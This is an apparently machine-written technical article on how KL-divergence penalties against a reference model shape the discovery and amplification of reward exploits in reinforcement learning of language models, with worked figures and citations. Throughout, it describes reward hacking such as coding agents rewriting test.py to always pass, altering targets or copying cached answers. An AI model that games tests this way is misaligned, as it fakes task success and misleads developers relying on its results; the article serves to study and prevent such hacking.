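# How a policy's divergence from its reference model enables discovery of reward exploits

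## Reference models, proxy rewards and how divergence is measured

Reinforcement learning trains a model by having it attempt a task many times, scoring each attempt, and making high-scoring behavior more likely. Developers of language models usually apply it late, to a model that can already write fluent text or working code. The score only approximates what the developers want, and training can raise the score in ways they did not intend. A standard defense is to keep the trained model close to the model it started from. How well this works depends partly on how developers define closeness.

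*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with a small example. A language model receives two Python files. The first, solution.py, contains some numbers, a target, and a blank for an arithmetic expression that must reach the target using each number once. The second, test.py, checks the expression. The model may edit both files, and it earns the same reward however it gets the tests to pass. It can solve the arithmetic, rewrite test.py so that the check always returns True, or change the target in solution.py to a number it can already reach.

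The *policy* is the model being trained, treated as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt (or over actions, for an agent that acts in steps). A *rollout* is one sampled attempt, from prompt to end. The *proxy reward* is the score that training maximizes, in this case 1 if the tests pass and 0 otherwise. The *true reward* is what the designers want, in this case 1 only if the expression solves the original problem; Khalifa and colleagues computed it to measure cheating but withheld it from training. A *reward exploit* is a behavior with high proxy reward and low true reward, such as editing the test file. *Reward hacking*, or specification gaming, occurs when a trained policy uses an exploit.

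True reward is rarely so easy to compute. Coding agents are more often judged by a proxy that *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) describes, hidden tests that fail before a bug is fixed and pass afterwards. Known exploits include deleting tests, writing special cases for the test inputs, and exiting early with a success status. Developers can close a loophole once they know about it. *Maco-RL* (2026) isolated and restored the protected test files, and removed the Git history from which models had been copying finished fixes. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) deliberately gave small models write access to the function that runs the tests, but concede that restricting permissions is generally the simpler remedy. Staying near a reference model matters most for exploits that developers have not yet identified.

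The *reference model* is the fixed model against which the policy's divergence is measured. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), it is usually the instruction-tuned model that training starts from, though it can be a checkpoint from an earlier round of reinforcement learning. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses the reference to define reward hacking. A proxy is reasonable if it correlates with true reward over the states and actions that the reference policy visits, and reward hacking occurs when optimizing such a proxy leaves true reward below what the reference achieved. This definition applies to a whole policy, whereas Khalifa and colleagues count individual rollouts. A policy that cheats on a tenth of its prompts and improves on the rest could therefore be hacking by Khalifa and colleagues' standard but not by that of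 *Correlated Proxies*.

### KL divergence and its direction

The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler or *KL divergence*. For a given prompt, with π the policy, π_ref the reference model and y a response,

KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ π(y) · log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ), summed over all responses y.

The KL divergence is the average, over responses drawn from the policy, of the logarithm of how many times more likely the policy was to produce each response than the reference model was. With natural logarithms, the unit is the *nat*. *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) interprets this quantity as the evidence one would expect to gain, from seeing the policy's output, that the policy rather than the reference had produced it.

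KL divergence is not symmetric, so the order of the two models matters. The average runs over the policy's own samples, so a response that the policy produces often and the reference almost never produces adds a large term, while a response that is likely under the reference but that the policy has dropped adds almost nothing. Cohen and colleagues favor this direction for safety reasons, because it heavily penalizes behavior that is nearly impossible under the reference.

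The literature also uses two other measures. *Chi-squared divergence* averages the probability ratio itself instead of its logarithm, then subtracts one, so large ratios count for far more. *Total variation distance* is the largest gap between the probabilities that the two models give to any one set of outcomes, and it doesn't take ratios into account.

Suppose the reference edits the test file in one response out of a million, and training raises that share while leaving the relative frequencies of all other responses alone (the cheapest way to do it, in KL terms). The costs follow directly from the definitions:

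| Share of responses using the exploit | KL(π‖π_ref) | KL(π_ref‖π) | Chi-squared | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.08 nats | 0.01 nats | 100 | 0.01 |
| 1 in 2 | 6.2 nats | 0.69 nats | 250,000 | 0.5 |
| always | 13.8 nats | infinite | 1,000,000 | 1 |

The figure for certainty is the logarithm of a million. For one half, it is 0.5 × log(500,000) + 0.5 × log(0.5), or 6.56 minus 0.35. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) approximate the divergence needed to raise an output of probability q to a small share α as α·log(α/q).

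In the top row, a ten-thousandfold increase in cheating adds less than a tenth of a nat of KL divergence, because the large log ratio applies to only one response in a hundred. Behavior that is rare under the reference model adds a lot to the divergence if the policy does it often but little if the policy does it occasionally, so a low average over many responses doesn't prove that all of them are ordinary. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) make a related point in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that some changes to a policy increase KL divergence without affecting reward, but a small, well-aimed change could alter behavior substantially while adding little divergence.

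### One token or a whole response

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, so divergence can be measured for a single token or for a whole response. Tang and Munos (2025) state in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* that the KL divergence of whole responses equals the expected sum of the per-token divergences, where the policy itself has written the preceding tokens. Reports therefore need to specify whether a figure is per token or per response. A shift of 6.2 nats over a 500-token response averages only about 0.012 nats per token, but nearly all of the 6.2 nats may come from the token at which the model opens test.py instead of solution.py. Cohen and colleagues extend the sum over an agent's entire lifetime.

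The difference also affects what training discourages. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) explains that a whole-response penalty penalizes each token for the divergence of everything that comes after it, whereas a per-token penalty counts only the token's own divergence. If opening the test file is fairly ordinary in itself but leads to very unusual edits, only the whole-response penalty discourages opening it.

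Summing over every possible response is infeasible, so training code estimates the divergence from the log ratios of sampled tokens. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) shows that the effect of the estimate depends on where it is used. Subtracting the plain log ratio from the reward pushes the policy in the right direction on average. Putting the same log ratio in the loss function and differentiating it gives a gradient that averages to zero, so there is no penalty. GRPO, a widely used training algorithm, instead differentiates a lower-variance estimate. Tang and Munos prove that for a single choice this yields the gradient of the *reversed* divergence, KL(π_ref‖π), but that summed over the tokens of a response, it doesn't correspond to any whole-response divergence. In the table's reversed column, raising the probability of the test edit to one half gives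 a divergence of 0.69 nats whether the reference makes that edit once in a million responses or once in a billion, which suggests why the reversal could matter for exploits. Two training runs that both report a "KL penalty" may therefore be discouraging different things.

### Penalty, budget and early stopping

A *divergence penalty* puts a price on distance. Training maximizes

expected proxy reward − β · KL(π‖π_ref),

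where the coefficient β sets the price of a nat. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a recent textbook, gives this as the typical objective for training on human feedback, with the score from the reward model usually arriving at the end of the response and the penalty spread over its tokens. A price does not forbid anything. In Wu and Tang's environment, passing all the tests is worth 3 points. For a model that solves nothing honestly, cheating successfully half the time would add 1.5 points on average, and a penalty on the one-in-a-million exploit would cancel that gain only with β above roughly 0.24. The number depends on the scale of the reward: multiply all rewards by ten and β must grow tenfold to have the same effect.

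A *KL budget* is a hard upper limit on divergence, however much reward the policy could gain by exceeding it. A fixed β does not reliably produce a fixed divergence. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) reports that runs with the same β and different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different divergences. Some of its experiments therefore adjusted β during training, by at most 2 percent per update, raising it when divergence exceeded a target and lowering it when divergence fell short. This amounts to a soft budget. The targets were 6 nats for vividly descriptive text and 10 nats for text with positive sentiment. If all of the divergence came from the exploit in the table, 6 nats would allow cheating in up to about 48 percent of responses, and 10 nats in up to about 76 percent.

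*Early stopping* ends training while the policy is still near the reference. Gao and colleagues found that without a penalty, divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so choosing when to stop sets an approximate limit on it. In their experiments, a penalty affected the measure of true quality much as early stopping did.

PPO, the algorithm used in much of this work, applies a further restraint that is easy to confuse with these. It discourages the policy from moving far from a *recent version of itself*, but many small steps can still take the policy far from where it began. Gao and colleagues point out that this restraint controls how fast the policy changes, and only indirectly how far it ends up from its starting point.

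### Where the penalty came from, and what it was for

In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) applied the idea to neural networks that generate sequences. They trained one network on existing melodies, froze a copy of it, and then trained another to follow rules of music theory while penalizing its KL divergence from the frozen copy. They did the same for strings that encode drug-like molecules. They wanted training to preserve what the network had learned from data because hand-written rewards are often incomplete and not fully trustworthy. The penalty also kept the output varied.

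Ziegler and colleagues applied the penalty to a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, and replaced hand-written reward rules with a reward model fitted to human comparisons. The penalty acted as an entropy bonus, which rewarded variety, and it kept the policy in the range where the reward model was valid. In the style tasks, they also relied on it to keep the text coherent and on topic, since the human labelers judged style. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, gave the first two reasons for using the penalty when they trained models to summarize Reddit posts.

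The reasons for keeping a policy near its reference are stronger for some rewards than for others. A model trained on human writing is good evidence of what fluent writing looks like, so staying near it should preserve fluency. A reward model trained mostly on samples from the reference is accurate on that kind of data, and a policy that moves away from the reference also moves away from that data. Neither argument applies as well to rewards that come from running tests, because a test suite has no training data and an edited test.py can be fluent Python. The reference seldom cheats, which is still some reason to stay near it, but KL divergence doesn't distinguish cheating from other rare behavior. A policy that always produces a correct and ingenious solution the reference would find once in a million attempts diverges by the same 13.8 nats as one that always produces an equally rare exploit.

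### Discovery, amplification and overoptimization

Training can reinforce an exploit only after some rollout contains it, and *discovery* is the first time one does. Ziegler and colleagues used two million rollouts per run. In that many rollouts, a policy that never moved from its reference would be expected to produce a one-in-a-million behavior about twice, and most likely would never produce a one-in-a-billion behavior. An attempt counts as discovery only if it works. In Wu and Tang's runs, many early rollouts rewrote the tests, but with checks that the model's own code then failed. Rewrites that only printed a message, and so always passed, came to dominate only from about step 25.

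*Amplification* is the rise in an exploit's frequency once training has sampled and rewarded it. Amplification accounts for most of the nats in the table. A penalty may have little effect on whether an exploit first appears but still limit how common it becomes.

*Overoptimization* is the stage at which proxy reward still rises while true reward falls. Stiennon and colleagues observed it in summaries, where people's preferences eventually became negatively correlated with the reward model's scores. It can happen without a single identifiable exploit, because a learned reward can gradually become less accurate. Amplification does not always cause overoptimization. If a model could not already solve a set of problems, cheating on them raises the proxy reward while the true reward stays at zero.

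## Why some exploits cannot be found from the starting model

PPO and GRPO are *on-policy* algorithms, meaning that the policy itself generates the rollouts that training scores. Discovery is therefore a matter of sampling. If each rollout contains an exploit with probability q, the chance that at least one of N independent rollouts contains it is

1 − (1 − q)^N,

or roughly 1 − e^(−qN) when q is small. Over Ziegler and colleagues' two million rollouts, that comes to 86 percent for a one-in-a-million exploit and 0.2 percent for a one-in-a-billion exploit. A run needs about 3/q rollouts for a 95 percent chance of discovery. The formula holds q fixed, but training changes q, so a policy that has moved away from its reference may soon produce something that the reference would almost never have produced.

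In *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) directly measured the discovery of correct answers to hard math problems, though not of exploits. Their *time to first positive* is the first training step at which any rollout sampled for a problem is correct. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 1,024 problems and compared two continuations of training from the same checkpoint, which differed only in the randomness of sampling. On one set of 134 problems that the checkpoint had failed, one continuation came to solve 12 on average and the other about 8. In the first continuation, about 120 training problems went from unsolved to solved, but 116 went from solved to unsolved. Some of these changes are probably noise, since 64 attempts per problem will often miss a solution that appears once in 64 attempts on average.

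GRPO compares the rollouts for a prompt with one another. It weights each rollout by its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. If all eight rollouts in a group fail, every weight is zero and nothing is reinforced. If one succeeds, it receives a weight of √7, or about 2.6. If all eight succeed, every weight is again zero, so cheating gets no reinforcement on a prompt that the policy already solves honestly every time. Training therefore reinforces an exploit mainly on prompts where honest attempts often fail.

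### Plateaus and sudden rises

Suppose the policy has only two options, the exploit with probability p and an honest attempt with probability 1 − p. A *softmax* function turns scores called logits into probabilities. With two options only the difference θ between the logits matters, and p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). Let Δ be the exploit's reward advantage, meaning its average reward minus that of an honest attempt. Expected reward equals the honest reward plus pΔ. Since dp/dθ = p(1 − p),

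d(expected reward)/dθ = p(1 − p)Δ.

*On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) shows that, with any number of options, the gradient for each option is its probability multiplied by the difference between its reward and the policy's average reward.

Rare exploits are slow to learn because the gradient contains a factor of p, the probability that the policy takes the exploit. Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019), in *Ray Interference*, attribute this factor to the source of the data. In supervised learning, where a teacher supplies the right answer, the corresponding gradient is proportional to 1 − p. On-policy training multiplies this by p because a policy that rarely takes an option rarely generates data about it.

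With learning rate η, θ grows at the rate ηp(1 − p)Δ, and p changes p(1 − p) times as fast as θ. Hence

dp/dt = ηΔ · p²(1 − p)².

While p is small, its growth rate is proportional to p², so rising from a starting value p₀ to one half takes about 1/(ηΔp₀). From a start of 1 in 10,000, the exact time is 10,017 in units of 1/(ηΔ). About half of that time passes before p doubles, and 99 percent passes before p reaches 1 percent. The rise from 1 percent to 50 percent takes only the last 108 units. A plot of the exploit's frequency would look flat for almost the whole run and then jump, with no change in the reward or the training method. Supervised training on examples of the exploit, with Δ = 1 for comparison, would raise p from 1 in 10,000 to one half in about 10 units.

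An exploit rate that stays under 1 percent for most of a run is therefore weak evidence that it will remain there. How long this plateau lasts also depends on how often the policy's honest attempts pass. If they pass 90 percent of the time and the exploit always passes, the difference Δ is 0.1, and the plateau lasts ten times as long as it would if honest attempts always failed.

This derivation uses the average gradient. A real run with 1,000 rollouts per step would sample a one-in-a-million exploit in about one step out of a thousand, and the gradients at all other steps would contain no information about the exploit's reward. In a group of 16, GRPO's division by the standard deviation increases the weight of a lone success by a factor of about four, but it doesn't make the first success happen sooner.

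Richer models of training also have plateaus. *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) proves that, on some problems, gradient ascent on a softmax policy stays far below the best achievable value for a number of steps proportional to the number of actions. This agrees with the 1/p₀ wait, because 1/p₀ equals the number of actions when the policy starts with its probability spread evenly. The best action can even become less likely at first, as in a chain of states that *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* (2021) constructs, where the best action's logit initially keeps falling while the logits of the alternatives rise.

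Schaul and colleagues found that sharing parameters between tasks can also delay learning. In their smallest example, two tasks share one parameter, and improving at one makes performance on the other worse. The policy often mastered one task, then plateaued before it began to learn the other. The plateaus disappeared when the tasks had separate parameters or when the training data no longer came from the policy. By analogy, learning honest skills might suppress an exploit until those skills stop improving. Researchers have also reported abrupt shifts toward exploits in simulators, but an abrupt shift alone is not enough to tell which of these mechanisms caused it.

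### How divergence brings exploits within reach

If a policy never diverged from its reference, q, the probability that a rollout contains the exploit, would stay the same throughout training. Divergence can raise q by making an early step of the exploit more common. Suppose an exploit requires step A, which the reference takes in 1 of 10,000 rollouts, and then step B, which follows A in 1 of 10,000 cases. In a coding task, A could be opening the test file before writing any code, and B could be editing it. The reference would complete both steps in 1 of 100 million rollouts, so a million rollouts would contain an average of 0.01 exploits.

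Those million rollouts contain step A about 100 times. If A earns reward on its own, for instance because reading the tests helps the policy write correct code, training can make A nearly certain. This increases the policy's divergence from the reference model by about log(10,000), or 9.2 nats. The next million rollouts should then contain about 100 complete exploits, even though training has not made B more likely after A.

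Intermediate values follow from the same definitions, if all of the divergence goes into step A:

| Share of rollouts with step A | KL(π‖π_ref) | Expected exploits in the next million | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0 nats | 0.01 | 1% |
| 1 in 100 | 0.04 nats | 1 | 63% |
| 1 in 10 | 0.60 nats | 10 | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 2 | 3.9 nats | 50 | over 99.9% |
| nearly all | 9.2 nats | 100 | over 99.9% |

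A KL budget would have to be extremely tight to prevent this discovery. The 6-nat target from one of Ziegler and colleagues' tasks would allow A in about 72 percent of rollouts. Even with a budget of 0.04 nats, the exploit would more likely than not appear in the next million rollouts. In a real run, other changes to the policy would use up some of the budget, but discovery would need only a small part of 6 nats.

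Stepping stones reduce the number of samples needed to discover an exploit, but not how far the policy must diverge from the reference model to perform it every time. A policy that always performs the full exploit has diverged by 18.4 nats, whether it found the steps together or one at a time. Finding both steps at once takes about 100 million rollouts on average, whereas finding A and then B takes about 10,000 rollouts each, plus the training in between.

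*RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao et al., 2025) demonstrated this with legitimate solutions rather than exploits. The team translated a puzzle game about sorting robots into a programming language they had invented, so no model could have seen it in training. A 4-billion-parameter model solved none of the problems in one puzzle family, even with 128 attempts at each. Training that rewarded only programs that passed every test made no progress. Rewarding the fraction of tests passed helped at first, but progress leveled off after about 100 steps, with fewer than 0.01 percent of programs fully correct. The team then continued training that model with reward only for passing every test. For about 450 steps, fewer than 1 percent of programs passed every test, and then the success rate rose suddenly to nearly 100 percent. At 768 rollouts per step, the plateau lasted roughly 350,000 rollouts.

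Partial credit can lead training to an exploit step by step in the same way. A program that fools one test out of ten earns a tenth of the reward, and training can build on that partial success.

The spacing between steps also matters. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a small transformer that learns to chain operations and is rewarded only for the final result. Beyond a certain chain length, the initial gradient is exponentially small. Training on a mixture of lengths overcomes this if each length is only modestly greater than the one before, because skill on shorter chains makes slightly longer ones learnable. If the gaps are large, training stalls on long plateaus and then jumps. The paper's experiments on multiplication showed the same contrast between closely and widely spaced digit counts. However, the proof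 assumes that a wrong sequence of operations almost never reaches the right result by accident, which rules out shortcuts. Applying the result to exploits is therefore an analogy, though a reasonable one, since neither the sampling problem nor the gradient depends on whether a rewarded behavior is honest.

Divergence can also take the policy into new states. An agent's actions determine which files, error messages or game positions it encounters next, and some exploits are available only in situations that the reference hardly ever reaches. For example, a coding agent might usually give up after ten commands. Training teaches it to persist, and after fifty commands it finds a cached file with the expected outputs. The reference might well have copied from that file half the time if it had got that far. The policy diverges in learning to persist, and a per-token penalty would not penalize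 the copying itself, because the reference would have been just as likely to copy.

With a learned reward model, divergence can also take the policy into regions the reward model's training data doesn't cover. Suppose developers train the reward model on 100,000 responses from the reference. A type of response with probability one in a million would appear 0.1 times on average, so the training data most likely contains no example of it. Its low probability under the reference therefore keeps it out of both the policy's early samples and the reward model's training data. As training makes the response more common, the policy begins to sample it, but the reward model still has no examples of it unless the developers collect new labels. The reward model must extrapolate to score such responses. Some of those scores will be too high, and training favors the responses that receive them. A fixed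 test suite differs because its flaws exist from the start and the policy only has to reach them.

### Whether training goes beyond the reference model

Researchers disagree about how much reinforcement learning extends what language models can do. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that the training mostly sharpens abilities the model already has. They rely on *pass@k*, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. After 450 training steps on 2,000 difficult math problems, a 7-billion-parameter model's pass@1 on those problems rose from 9.9 to 42.5 percent, but its pass@256 fell from 67.2 to 64.3 percent. On held-out problems, pass@256 fell from 69.1 to 63.9 percent.

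The problems solved before and after training also overlapped heavily. On the 30 problems of a 2024 mathematics competition, a trained model solved 19, all among the 23 that its base model could solve. In a sample of coding problems, another trained model solved 20, all but one of which its starting model also solved. The base model also assigned fairly high likelihood to the trained model's responses, although Yue and colleagues checked this on only two problems.

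Yue and colleagues attribute the pattern to the size of the space of possible texts. Pretraining guides sampling toward sensible responses, and responses far from those are usually nonsense and earn no reward. Training then concentrates on successes that were already fairly likely. The researchers acknowledge that even random text would contain a solution given an astronomical number of attempts, so their claim is limited to feasible numbers of samples.

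Sun and colleagues' puzzle result is the clearest counterexample, since their model went from no successes in 128 attempts per problem to almost complete success. The starting model may still have assigned correct programs a non-negligible probability. If the 128 attempts covered each of the family's 100 test problems, 12,800 failures are compatible with a success rate of about 1 in 4,000. But all-or-nothing training failed from the starting model and succeeded from the warmed-up one, so the warm-up made the difference in practice.

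In *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025) try to counter the sharpening that standard training causes. They add a novelty bonus to the reward, which is large when the model's internal representation of a response differs from its representations of the other responses to the same prompt. On a 7-billion-parameter model, the bonus preserved or improved pass@k at large k, where ordinary GRPO fell below the base model. On competition problems, 80 attempts from the model trained with the bonus did as well as 256 from the GRPO model. The base model also assigned lower probability to the responses of the model trained with the bonus than to its own, whereas it assigned higher probability to those of the GRPO model.

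If, as the sharpening view holds, a trained policy mostly uses behavior that the reference already produces now and then, developers could sample the reference many times before training, read the responses with the highest rewards, and fix the loopholes they find. They would need about 3/q samples to catch a given exploit with 95 percent confidence. This search would miss exploits that depend on a stepping stone, like the sequence of A and B above, unless developers repeated it on later checkpoints.

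A novelty bonus can make these exploits easier to find by rewarding an unusual first step toward them that the task reward ignores. Tuyls and colleagues tested such a bonus on tasks with checkable answers. They leave the problem of exploring without such checks, while limiting reward hacking, to future work.

### Why exploits can be easier to discover than good solutions

The evidence for sharpening comes from tasks such as competition problems, where a solution to one problem rarely solves another. Yue and colleagues' 450-step run used 128 prompts per step and eight rollouts per prompt, which makes 460,800 rollouts but only about 230 for each training problem. A solution with a probability of 1 in 100,000 per rollout would have a 0.2 percent chance of ever appearing. An exploit that disables the tests works on every coding problem, so with the same probability per rollout it would have a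 99 percent chance of appearing at least once in a run of that size, and training could then spread it to other prompts. Pass@k is calculated separately for each problem, so it is a poor guide to exploits that work across problems.

Yue and colleagues' explanation also depends on an accurate reward. Unusual responses to a math problem earn nothing because a checker compares the final answer with a known one. But a learned reward model may give nonsense a high score, and a disabled test suite accepts anything. A flawed reward therefore does less to keep the policy near the reference model's usual output.

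The experiments by Yue and colleagues also give the policy little chance to reach new states, because the models write a single response and are then graded on it. Yue and colleagues suggest that repeated interaction with an environment could let models generate new experience and learn from it. Coding agents already work this way, so they probably have more opportunities to find both better solutions and exploits than these results indicate.

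A mostly accurate reward can still favor an exploit over correct answers. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) models training with a verifier that sometimes errs. In this model, incorrect answers die out if the verifier accepts correct answers more often than incorrect ones, and take over if it accepts incorrect answers more often. Experiments on programming tasks with artificial noise reproduced this boundary. However, exploits concentrate a verifier's errors in particular kinds of answers. Suppose a test suite accepts 95 percent of correct programs, 2 percent of incorrect programs on average, and every program that uses a certain exploit. Based on the average rates, incorrect programs should die out. But the exploit has an advantage of 0.05 over correct programs, and the plateau derivation implies that it will eventually displace them, after a wait 20 times as long as with an advantage of 1.

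### How a divergence penalty affects exploration

In the two-option model, a penalty with coefficient β changes the gradient to

p(1 − p) · [Δ − β · log(odds of the exploit now / odds under the reference)].

At the start of training, the policy and the reference model have the same odds of producing an exploit, and the penalty term is zero. The penalty therefore does nothing to delay the first appearance of a single-step exploit and barely resists the first increases in its frequency. It affects discovery indirectly, by limiting how common the intermediate behaviors that lead to an exploit become and how far the policy moves into new states or unlabeled regions.

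Deng, Wei and colleagues (2025) argue in *Unlocking Reasoning Capabilities in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning Exploration* that the usual penalty, KL(π‖π_ref), keeps trained models within the abilities of their base models. They prove that the best policy under this penalty gives zero probability to any response that has zero probability under the reference. Real language models use a softmax, which gives every response a nonzero probability, so the result doesn't strictly apply to them. The penalty also can't fully explain sharpening, because pass@256 still fell when Yue and colleagues removed the KL term in their 450-step run.

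Deng and colleagues replaced the penalty with one based on the opposite direction, KL(π_ref‖π), which lets the policy put probability where the reference has none. They then gave each model 1,024 attempts at hard competition problems. The base models solved none. Models trained using GRPO with the usual penalty solved between 12.5 and 25 percent, and those trained with the full version of the new method solved between 12.5 and 48 percent. Models trained with the usual penalty could therefore still solve problems that were practically out of reach for their base models, though the alternative generally let them solve more. If the problems were classed as hard because the base models had failed them, some of both gains would be luck, since the base models might also have solved a few in a fresh set of attempts.

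Yue and colleagues also tested the KL penalty. Training with a coefficient of 0.001 gave about the same pass@1 as training without the penalty, but a much lower pass@128. This is surprising because researchers introduced the penalty partly to preserve variety, but the result comes from a single comparison.

In *Ignore the KL Penalty!*, Vassoyan, Beau and Plaud (2025) looked at the effect token by token. They trained an 85-million-parameter model with the GPT-2 architecture to add numbers of up to seven digits and write out each step of the calculation. They then used reinforcement learning to teach it eight-digit addition, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. Before reinforcement learning, the model correctly added two seven-digit numbers 98.9 percent of the time and two eight-digit numbers 48.8 percent of the time, but it never correctly added two nine-digit numbers.

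Most of the failures on longer numbers came from a few *critical tokens*. When the model copied out a number longer than any in its earlier training, it tended to drop a digit or close the bracket too soon, and the final answer was then always wrong. The model was also much less certain at these tokens than elsewhere. To learn the new task, it had to depart from the pretrained model at exactly these tokens, but a standard penalty discourages departure at every token, including these.

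Vassoyan and colleagues therefore multiplied the penalty at each token by the pretrained model's certainty, on a scale from 0 to 1, raised to the power of 150. A certainty of 0.999 leaves 86 percent of the penalty in place, while a certainty of 0.87, roughly the level of the critical tokens, leaves almost none. With the standard penalty and a coefficient of 5, the probability of the right choice at critical tokens often rose and then fell back toward its initial value. It stayed high after rising with the modified penalty, and accuracy improved faster.

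The size of the benefit is uncertain. The main text reports a significant improvement, but a further test over nine random seeds found that the modified penalty only "slightly outperforms" the standard one for exponents from 10 to 500, with wide error margins. Performance began to decline at an exponent of 1,000 and collapsed at 10,000. Vassoyan and colleagues do not describe a run without a penalty, so the experiment cannot show how much the standard penalty reduced performance overall.

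The eight-digit experiment is also more about amplification than discovery. The model already got about half of these additions right, so training had successes to reinforce from the first step, and the penalty made it harder to turn them into a reliable habit. The penalty should also make bad habits harder to learn. Relaxing it where the reference is uncertain would help the policy learn an extra digit, but it would equally help a coding model that was uncertain whether to open solution.py or test.py to settle on the test file.

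## What the mathematics promises for a divergence penalty, and where it fails

A divergence penalty does little to suppress an exploit when the exploit first appears, but it largely determines how common the exploit would be after perfect optimization. For the usual objective, expected proxy reward minus β · KL(π‖π_ref), an exact formula gives this final frequency from the reference model's probabilities, the proxy rewards and β. The formula assumes that training finds every response worth finding, so it describes how much training amplifies an exploit but not whether training discovers it.

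### The best policy under a penalty

Let R(x) be the proxy reward of a response x, and define

π*(x) = π_ref(x) · exp(R(x)/β) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms gives R(x) = β·log Z + β·log(π*(x)/π_ref(x)). Substituting this for the reward in the objective makes the π_ref terms cancel, which leaves

β·log Z − β·KL(π‖π*).

The first term doesn't depend on the policy. KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is π*. If penalized training succeeds completely, it multiplies the reference probability of each response by exp(R/β) and rescales the results to sum to 1.

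Now suppose, as in the two-option model, that the reference produces an exploit with probability q and otherwise makes an honest attempt, and that the exploit earns Δ more reward. Z cancels when one probability is divided by the other, so under the best policy the odds of the exploit are

q/(1 − q) · exp(Δ/β).

This is also the point at which the penalized gradient in the two-option model reaches zero. The exploit accounts for half of all responses when Δ/β equals ln((1 − q)/q), or approximately when

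β ≈ Δ / ln(1/q).

For a one-in-a-million exploit with an advantage of 1, the threshold is 1/13.8, or 0.072. The exploit dominates below that value and quickly becomes rare above it. Because the threshold depends on the logarithm of q, making the exploit a thousand times rarer lowers it only to 0.048.

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) describes 0.001 as a commonly used coefficient. With β = 0.001 and Δ = 1, the formula favors any exploit whose probability under the reference exceeds about 10^−434. Most of these exploits are too improbable for any run to sample. So if honest attempts earn nothing and the penalty is this small, which exploits take over depends in practice only on which ones the run discovers.

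### What moves the threshold

The threshold scales with the reward, so with Wu and Tang's 3 points for passing all the tests, it is 0.22 for the same exploit. GRPO complicates this because it divides rewards by the group's standard deviation. In the version that *GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) applies to image generators, training divides the reward but not the penalty, which it subtracts afterwards. If a share p of a large group uses the exploit and all other attempts earn the same lower reward, the gap between the two rewards after division is 1/√(p(1 − p)), whatever it was before. At p = ½ the gap is 2, and the threshold becomes 2/13.8, or 0.145. An exploit worth an extra hundredth of a point then gets as much weight as one worth a full point, provided that nothing else makes rewards vary within the group.

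The direction of the divergence matters even more. GX-Chen and colleagues show that with a penalty on the reversed divergence, KL(π_ref‖π), the best policy is

π(x) = β · π_ref(x) / (Λ − R(x)),

where Λ is a constant, larger than any reward, that makes the probabilities sum to one. In the two-option model with a very rare exploit and β smaller than Δ, this gives the exploit a share of about 1 − β/Δ. The exploit's rarity has dropped out.

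| β (with Δ = 1) | Usual penalty, exploit one in a million | Usual penalty, exploit one in a billion | Reversed penalty, either exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.01% | 0.00001% | 80% |
| 0.1 | 2.2% | 0.002% | 90% |
| 0.07 | 62% | 0.16% | 93% |
| 0.05 | 99.8% | 33% | 95% |
| 0.04 | over 99.9% | 99% | 96% |

The last column matters because of Tang and Munos's result for GRPO's penalty on a single choice. That result is a reason for caution about GRPO's implementation, but it does not predict what will happen with a language model, which makes many choices per response.

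Replacing the reference during training also weakens the penalty. With β = 0.1, the probability of the one-in-a-million exploit settles at 2.2 percent. If developers then make the trained policy the new reference and train again, the odds grow by another factor of exp(10), and the probability reaches 99.8 percent. Two complete rounds at β = 0.1 are equivalent to one at 0.05. He et al. update their reference periodically because they find that a fixed one slows learning and discourages useful new behavior. They combine this with a penalty on only the most suspect samples, roughly 10 percent of each batch, which rank much higher on the proxy reward than on two other reward models that training does not optimize. This could catch an exploit that scores highly only on the proxy, but would miss one that scores highly on all three.

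### Concentration on one kind of answer

GX-Chen and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning makes a model's output less varied because the best policy under the objective usually has little variety, so even training that works perfectly will remove variety. Many researchers had blamed the direction of the KL divergence instead.

One cause is small differences in reward. If the reference gives two responses equal probability and one earns 0.1 more, the best policy at β = 0.001 makes that one e^100, or about 2.7 × 10^43, times more likely than the other. A slight scoring error in favor of an exploit can therefore virtually eliminate honest answers that were equally likely under the reference.

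If the rarer response earns more, β determines which response the policy prefers. In a small simulation, GX-Chen and colleagues gave a policy two groups of good responses. The more familiar group earned a reward of 0.75 and the rarer one 1.0, with log probabilities of −4.05 and −5.95 under the reference model. The predicted switching point is the reward gap divided by the log-probability gap, 0.25/1.9, or about 0.132. The trained policy's preference changed between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10, consistent with that prediction.

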